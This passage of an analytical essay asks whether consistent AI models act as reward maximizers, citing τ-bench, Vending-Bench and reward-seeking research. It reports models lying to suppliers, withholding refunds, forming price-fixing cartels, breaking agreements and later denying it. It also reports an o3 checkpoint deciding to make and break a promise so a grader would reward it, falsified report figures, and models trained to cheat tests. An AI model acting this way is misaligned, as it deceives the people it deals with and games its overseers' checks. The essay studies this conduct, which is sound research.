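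But the model may instead have been following a norm of helping the customer as far as the rules allow. Anthropic attributes the behavior to empathy. When a simulated customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

Offering to cancel and rebook is sometimes the correct response rather than an evasion, as in an example Yao and colleagues use to illustrate τ-bench. A customer wants to change a basic-economy flight, and the manual forbids changes but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent refuses the change, notes that the ticket is less than a day old, and offers to cancel it and book another. A model that has learned to look for permitted alternatives could easily do the same in a case where the airline wants a flat refusal, as a well-meaning human employee might.

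Anthropic then reworded the policy to make clear that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, not just direct modification, and Opus 4.5 stopped using workarounds. An agent that put the customer's outcome above the airline's rules would still have had a reason to look for them, so the change is evidence that Opus 4.5 treated the rule as a limit and didn't simply weigh it against the benefit to the customer.

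The rewording doesn't show whether the model respects the purpose of a rule or only its wording, because the new wording covers every workaround. A better test would give the reason for the rule without mentioning workarounds, for instance by saying that basic-economy tickets are cheap because passengers give up the right to change them. A model that follows only the wording would still upgrade the ticket and then change it, while one that respects the purpose would refuse.

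The two-stage model fits the evidence best. Opus 4.5 seems to have ruled out the actions the manual explicitly prohibited and then chosen the best remaining one for the customer. That makes it a limited maximizer, but the reported case involves a bereaved customer with a lot at stake. A hard maximizer would use the same workaround to save a customer one dollar, and Anthropic doesn't report testing that.

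### What training on the original grader would have rewarded

Suppose a developer trained a model on the original airline tasks, and the model initially refused half of these requests and worked around the rule in the other half. Each refusal would score 1 and each workaround 0. GRPO, the usual training algorithm, would make refusals more likely until workarounds had almost disappeared, so pass@1 would have selected for a policy that follows the rule.

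If the grader had checked only whether the customer ended up on the new flight, the marks would have been reversed, and the same training would have produced a model that always used the workaround. Decision entropy would fall to about zero in both cases. Scoring single attempts pushes the model towards making the same decision every time, but the grader determines which decision that is.

The effect of rewarding a model for refusals is harder to predict. The model might learn to respect the purpose of a rule, or it might learn to refuse everyone with a basic-economy ticket and so fail the customer who booked less than a day ago. Training on a mix of customers who should and shouldn't be refused would favor a model that reads the rules closely, because always refusing or always rebooking would fail some tasks.

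A model trained on the original tasks would learn to match the answer keys, some of which are faulty. This usually means obeying the manual, but where a key requires a cancellation that the manual forbids, the model scores 1 for breaking the rule.

### When every dollar counts

Other benchmarks have no pass mark. Backlund and Petersson (2025) created *Vending-Bench* to test whether models stay coherent over a long job made of simple steps, and found that their performance often deteriorated. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and manages stock. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, this version also added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the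 year, averaged over several runs.

An extra dollar adds a dollar to this score whether the model already has $5,000 or $15,000, so the best policy is to maximize money.

Balances have grown quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged $4,967 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra leads the September 2026 leaderboard with $15,515. Claude Opus 5 is only $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs gives margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181 for the two, so a buyer can't tell which of them earns more. A developer who trained on the balance could still reward small gains, because GRPO scales up small differences within a group of attempts.

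#### Treatment of customers, suppliers and rivals

The balance also doesn't reflect how the model made its money, except where bad conduct reduces its sales. Andon Labs therefore reads the runs and reports on conduct separately.

Several models treated customers badly. Claude Opus 4.6 promised refunds that it didn't pay. Opus 5 made no such promises, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, but it ignored complaints from customers who deserved refunds.

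Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models in its title lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and had made this a written policy.

In the Arena version of the benchmark, several models run vending machines at the same location. Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing cartel there, as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes. The model also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later.

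The summer 2026 contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 also began with price coordination. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, citing TechCrunch. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 without telling it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Without being told to, Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

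#### Whether bad conduct pays

The evidence for a link between profit scores and selection for dishonesty is mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model showed none of the deception Andon Labs had seen in recent Claude models, though it still joined some price cartels, and that it earned much less than earlier versions of Opus and Sonnet. These results seem to support the link, but the model may have earned less for other reasons, such as being easier for dishonest suppliers to cheat.

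Dishonest models do not always come out ahead. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had an interest in the result. Opus 5.5 also deceived its suppliers, and it averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. The benchmark therefore doesn't require dishonesty, but it gives a model no reason to avoid dishonesty that raises its earnings.

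Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier, more deceptive models. Andon Labs suspects this is partly because training environments reward bad behavior, which models then find ways to justify to themselves. Results from a finished model can't confirm that, because they don't show what the developer rewarded.

The Vending-Bench 2 runs can't show that the models are maximizers by disposition either, because the models were told to make as much money as they could, and an obedient agent with that instruction would also pursue every dollar. Adding a short code of conduct to the instructions would help distinguish the two. An obedient agent would then give up the profit from lying to suppliers, while a maximizer would look for a form of lying that the code didn't mention.

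Models may also behave differently because they know they are in a simulation. In its own audits, published in July 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published its account of Opus 5 breaking agreements. According to TechFeed, Petersson says nobody has established whether models reliably distinguish a benchmark from a real business, so it isn't safe to dismiss the conduct as play-acting.

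A model can also score lower because it suspects it is being tested. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth. A low balance is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't trying to maximize it.

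### Which tests reward the last small gain

The common types of test differ in what they do with a small improvement in an outcome that is already acceptable.

| Type of test | Example | What earns credit | Does a slightly better outcome score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | AIME | The correct final answer | No |
| Hidden unit tests | SWE-bench | Any code that passes the tests | No, unless the tests measure it |
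| Policy compliance | τ-bench retail and airline | The one final database in the answer key | Only if the customer asks for the best permitted option |
| Profit | Vending-Bench 2 | Every dollar in the bank | Yes, always |

Binary scores record only whether an answer passes, so an elegant solution to a competition problem scores no higher than a clumsy one with the same final answer. Hidden unit tests, which run a program's code but are not shown to the model, are also pass/fail. A repair that also makes the program a little faster scores no higher than one that only fixes the fault.

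Policy-compliance tests come closest to rewarding a consistent rule-follower, since they can penalize an agent for taking a forbidden gain, however large. Profit tests come closest to rewarding a maximizer. A developer aiming for high scores on both would want an agent that follows a policy when there is one and maximizes profit when instructed to.

Profit tests are becoming more common. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several recent ones besides Vending-Bench, including simulations of online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. It also notes that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded. Some newer benchmarks therefore also profile an agent's abilities or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

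Any of these graders may pass an attempt that didn't do the job. A program can satisfy unit tests by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. In τ-bench, an agent that does nothing passes when the right outcome is a refusal and the answer key requires no particular facts, because the database is already in the correct state. Pass@1 rewards a model for taking such a shortcut whenever the shortcut is even slightly more likely to pass than doing the job.

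Checks on how the agent worked can close some of these gaps. Tasks in τ²-bench can require particular actions as well as a final state, and can check whether the conversation meets a written condition, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of a fault. But an agent that solves the problem properly in a way the task's writer didn't think of will fail if it skips a required action.

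## Whether more consistent models choose more like maximizers

In the airline tests, Claude Opus 4.5 treated a rule as a limit and looked for the best option it allowed. This behavior doesn't test the argument's third premise, that a low-entropy policy takes the highest-valued option however small its lead. To check the premise, researchers would have to measure both how consistent a model's decisions are and how closely those decisions follow a ranking of outcomes. Most of the relevant experiments measure only one.

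### Whether a model's choices fit a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked the questions repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and calculated how often the model chose each outcome.

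They then fitted a utility function to the answers. The fit gives each outcome a bell curve of utilities with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. As in the softmax formula, a lead counts only in proportion to the noise. If σ is 1 for both outcomes, a lead of 0.01 wins 50.3% of the time, and an outcome needs a lead of about 3.3 to win 99% of the time. A model can therefore fit a utility function perfectly and still ignore small gains.

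Larger models were more decisive, and more consistent when the same comparison was framed differently. A utility function also fitted their choices better. The probability of a preference cycle, which makes a money pump possible, fell below 1% for the largest models.

Consistency alone can't produce that last result. Suppose a model has a favorite in every pair of outcomes and picks it with probability p. If the favorites come from a ranking, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes is p(1 − p), but if a coin toss decided each favorite, the chance averages 25% whatever p is.

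| How often the model picks its favorite | Chance of a cycle, with a ranking | Chance of a cycle, without one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 25% |
| 99% | 1% | 25% |

The largest models' answers follow something close to a ranking, unlike the refund decisions made by coin toss. But the fall in cycles as models grow could come from more orderly rankings, less noise around the same rankings, or both.

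The fitted utilities can't show whether a model takes the better option "however small its lead", because the size of the lead is estimated from the choices themselves. If a model always picks the parrot over a goldfish, the fit gives the parrot a large lead relative to the noise. A hard maximizer that barely prefers parrots would produce the same data as a noisy chooser that strongly prefers them.

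#### Decisions outside the forced choice

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, and the share grew with scale. This is evidence that the rankings carry over to free-form answers, but the share is still well below the 100% expected of a hard maximizer of those utilities.

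Two further tests measured how a model's utilities relate to one another. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. In 20 two-step scenarios, larger models also came closer to valuing intermediate states according to where they were likely to lead. That pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

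Some of the rankings conflict with what a model says when asked directly. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright. The ranking may be the model's real objective and the denial superficial. Or the model might apply a norm of treating lives equally only when it recognizes that the question is about nationality, as a rule-follower with a background ranking would. An agent at work usually has instructions and can recognize such a question, so the forced choices don't show whether the ranking or the norm would govern its actions.

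#### Wording and option order

Answers to forced choices can depend on the wording of the question and on which option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues handle order effects by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. This method records a model that always answers "A" as exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, even though its decision entropy is zero in each order.

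Averaging can also hide a reversal. Suppose a model picks the parrot every time when the parrot comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The average is 70%, so the fit ranks the parrot higher, even though the model usually picks the goldfish when the parrot comes second. This matters less for the largest models if their answers vary little between framings. But a deployed agent gets each request in just one framing, so the average may be a poor guide to what it does.

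A model that can answer only "A" or "B" also can't show a preferential gap by declining to rank two outcomes, so a stable choice between them is weak evidence that it ranks them.

Scale seems to affect consistency differently in agent work. In the Princeton tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Those tests used different models and tasks, but they provide no evidence that the models with the most orderly preferences also act most consistently.

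### Whether models use everything they can do

A maximizer should use whatever abilities help it achieve its objective. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines *goal-directedness* as how fully a model uses the abilities it has toward a goal, so a model that fails because it lacks a skill isn't rated less goal-directed. The paper tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that combine several abilities, and found that most weren't fully goal-directed.

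Suppose a purchasing agent is told to find the cheapest of ten suppliers. It can read and compare all ten quotes, but it stops after three and picks the cheapest of those. If it stops after the same three every time, its decision entropy is zero, but this consistency doesn't make it read the other seven quotes, so it can miss a cheaper supplier.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changed an agent's environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first, but it was affected by difficulty and by cues that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task. Because consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability, the paper also used *activation probes*, small classifiers used to look for goal-related information in a model's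 internal state. Sensitivity to an irrelevant cue is harder to explain if the agent thoroughly maximizes the assigned goal, though a maximizer could also mistake the cue for something useful.

These results are evidence against treating current models as full maximizers of the goals they are given. They don't show whether a model might pursue some other goal more thoroughly.

### Whether errors are random or systematic

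Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things on different runs. They used the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around the average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if all errors are systematic and 1 if they are all random.

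Suppose the refund agent should wait for the manager but splits the refund with probability q. If we score a split as 1 and waiting as 0, the agent's mean squared error is q, of which q² is bias and q(1 − q) is variance. Dividing the variance by the total error gives an error-incoherence of 1 − q, which is 0.9 for an agent that splits 10% of refunds and 0 for one that always splits.

#### Longer reasoning and larger models

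Hägele and colleagues generally took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which now have stronger successors. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error.

Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were still more incoherent, with similar accuracy. But a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so raising the budget isn't the same as selecting runs in which a model happened to reason for longer.

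As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy general-knowledge questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these networks got larger, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance).

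Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They also argue that only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a complex system could behave would optimize a fixed objective, so nobody should expect optimizers without considerable effort. The count is fair, but it has the same weakness as the count of rankings among deterministic patterns, since training doesn't produce behaviors at random, and developers are putting in considerable effort.

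#### Why low variance doesn't identify an objective

Low variance doesn't show that an agent is maximizing, even if high variance is evidence that it isn't. An agent that always splits refunds has the same bias, the same variance and an error-incoherence of zero whether it wants to close tickets sooner, misread the manual or settled on splitting by a single coin toss.

Bias doesn't identify the objective either, because it depends on a target that the researcher supplies. The agent that always splits has the largest possible error if the target is "wait for the manager" and no error if the target is "close the ticket quickly". This is why Hägele and colleagues restricted most of their experiments to tasks with a well-defined right answer.

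In one experiment, they directly made a model more consistent by averaging its answers. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of hard science questions and averaged the answers' probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. A business that averaged repeated answers this way would get steadier decisions without changing the model's typical answer. This is close to a direct counterexample to the third premise, although the questions were about science and no answer brought a forbidden gain.

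Hägele and colleagues also describe a case where consistent errors should come to dominate. They divide bias into two gaps, one between the model and its training objective, and another between that objective and what its developers intended. They expect the first gap and the variance to shrink while the second gap remains. A more capable model would then more reliably do what a faulty grader rewards.

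### Whether training makes models side with the grader

When a grader rewards what developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), mostly from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on those beliefs.

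The experiment used two copies of each model, each trained on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If a model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's, each copy should use the style its own documents say the grader prefers more often than the other copy does.

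The documents included a second authority because a first attempt, which described only one authority's preference, failed. Models often inferred that the other authorities shared that preference, so a model might write in the grader's preferred style because it had concluded that users wanted it too.

#### Results for o3

Højmark's team mainly tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The tests covered three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. The grader's preferred style conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, with invented European Union laws.

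Later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general. The size of the rise varied. It was clear on short programming problems and a task about promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets.

In the higher-stakes task about promises, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish the job without that tool. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these roles. The entropy columns below are calculated from the reported rates.

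| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Entropy, grader rewards completion | Entropy, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.67 nats | 0.55 nats |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 0.39 nats | 0.30 nats |

When the checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded completion, the early one's odds of breaking the promise roughly doubled, and the late one's rose by a factor of about 68. A similar gap appeared in tests of whether models would falsify figures in a report.

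In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated broken commitments as failures, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers chose that example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

They also tested models that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5 the figures were 2 and 15.

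#### How far this supports the third premise

This is the best evidence that training can produce something like a maximizer. The researchers specified the objective in advance, changed what would satisfy it, and correctly predicted which way the late checkpoint's behavior would shift. A fixed habit of keeping or breaking promises would not have reversed in response to that change.

The late checkpoint was also more consistent than the early one in both conditions, so lower entropy accompanied stronger pursuit of an objective here. The comparison is rough because each rate pools about 300 samples and much besides entropy changed between the checkpoints.

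More importantly, a model loyal to OpenAI's leadership could have the same entropies. If the late checkpoint had followed leadership's preferences, it might have broken the promise 9% of the time when leadership wanted honesty and 87% of the time when leadership wanted the task finished. The two entropies would then be the same but in opposite columns. Consistency rose during training, but we can tell whose preferences the model was following only by comparing its choices under different beliefs about what leadership wanted.

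The experiment also didn't test a small lead, because the documents described a grader that rewarded completion at all costs, which made the model's choice one between a pass and a fail. A model that obeys the grader as its highest authority would behave the same way, without weighing how much reward each option brings. To tell that model from a reward maximizer, the documents would have to describe a grader that gives slightly more reward for breaking the promise than for keeping it.

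### Why reward-seeking might spread during training

Thoughts about graders can become more common even if no grader rewards them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which selection changes a trait's average level in proportion to the trait's covariance with fitness. In reinforcement learning, reward takes the place of fitness.

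Suppose that in half its attempts, a model thinks about what the checker will accept. Those attempts pass 60% of the time and the others 50%. The covariance between the trait and passing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.025, so the trait spreads even though the checker has no access to it. If both kinds of attempt passed equally often, the covariance would be zero and this pressure would disappear. A trait that doesn't show up in any action can't spread. In the paper's GRPO training of a small simulated policy, traits correlated with reward rose and negatively correlated traits fell, as the equation predicts.

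The speed of the change depends on how much rewards vary. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the log-odds of a behavior grow with its reward advantage, measured in standard deviations of reward within a group of attempts. A related equation predicted how much different parts of the reward would rise across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. The log-odds equation also predicted, using only measurements from before training, whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

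Suppose splitting earns the refund agent 0.01 more reward than waiting. While failures elsewhere in the task give rewards a standard deviation of 0.5, that difference is only 0.02 standard deviations. If the agent stops failing and splits half its refunds, the standard deviation falls to 0.005 and the same difference becomes 2 standard deviations, so the log-odds of splitting grow 100 times as fast. Under this equation, a small gain can have little effect on training for most of a run and a large effect near the end, provided the reward records it.

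#### The effect of more varied training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework against several reinforcement-learning setups. One possible pressure is the variety of the training. The blog post *Physics of RL* presents the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

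For example, suppose a developer can run 100,000 training attempts, split evenly between environments. If a trick works in only one environment, the model can practice it in 1,000 attempts when there are 100 environments, but in only ten when there are 10,000. The model can learn a strategy that works everywhere from all 100,000 attempts in both cases, if lessons from one environment carry over to the others.

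*Physics of RL* applies this idea in a toy model where each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. In the simulations, the more environments training covered, the rarer reward-seeking could be at the start and still win. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives some advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also treats the two kinds of skill as completely separate, which the post's author calls unrealistic, and the post doesn't test the predictions on real models.

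The post's author accepts that reward-seeking might never appear, even in an infinitely long run, because a model could memorize a good action for every training environment without representing reward at all. One commenter suggested that reward-seeking might just be an addition to the skills specific to each environment, one that adds overhead without improving results. The commenter also noted that arithmetic generalizes well and isn't reward-seeking.

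Following instructions also works on almost every task, so more varied training could strengthen obedience as well as reward-seeking. Their scores differ only on tasks where the grader rewards something the instructions don't ask for. If that happens on 2% of tasks, a perfect reward-seeker passes 100% and a perfectly obedient model passes 98%. The advantage of reward-seeking then comes entirely from those faulty tasks, and a developer could remove it by repairing them.

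### Which pressure is responsible

Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of the shift, because tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function. This fits their results, because the shift appeared between checkpoints of a single run. But they didn't compare that run with one that used a different kind of reward, so they can't isolate the cause.

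This explanation doesn't depend on single-attempt scoring. Suppose working out what the grader rewards raises the chance of success on a task from 50% to 60%. Pass@1 rises by ten points, pass@8 rises from 99.6% to 99.9%, and pass^8 rises from 0.4% to 1.7%. All three scores rise, though by very different amounts, so switching from one attempt to eight would change the strength of the incentive without reversing it.

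Demand for reliability is an even less direct cause. The experiment didn't compare models trained for buyers who wanted consistency with models trained for buyers who didn't. But demand can affect the grader. In the promise task, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A buyer who tested the model while it believed this would find it fairly reliable, and would have no way of knowing that its reliability depended on a belief about grading.

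The choice of reward matters more than the use of reinforcement learning itself. In a forum discussion, *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one participant argued that training rewards outcomes and so strengthens reasoning that is good at achieving them. Another replied that rewarding outcomes is a common design choice, and that training could instead reward a good result only when principled reasoning produced it. That would help only if the grader could judge the reasoning. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that looks principled while still seeking reward.

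### Testing a small gain against a rule

None of these experiments tests the third premise directly, because none varies a small gain that conflicts with a rule while also measuring how consistent the model is. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to varying a gain in small steps. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months, and fitted a smooth curve to the choices to find the sum at which each model was indifferent. Dollars are a scale that doesn't depend on the model's choices, so the steepness of such a curve could show how sharply a model responds to a little more money. But taking the money broke no rule, and they used the curves to study patience.

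Højmark and colleagues' method could supply the rule. Researchers could train copies of one checkpoint on documents in which breaking a promise earns 1%, 10% or 50% more reward than keeping it, then run each copy many times on the same task. If the third premise is right, checkpoints with lower decision entropy should break the promise for a smaller extra reward. If consistency and maximizing are separate, some low-entropy checkpoints should keep the promise even at 50%. Repeating the test with different wordings would show whether the threshold depends on how the task is phrased.
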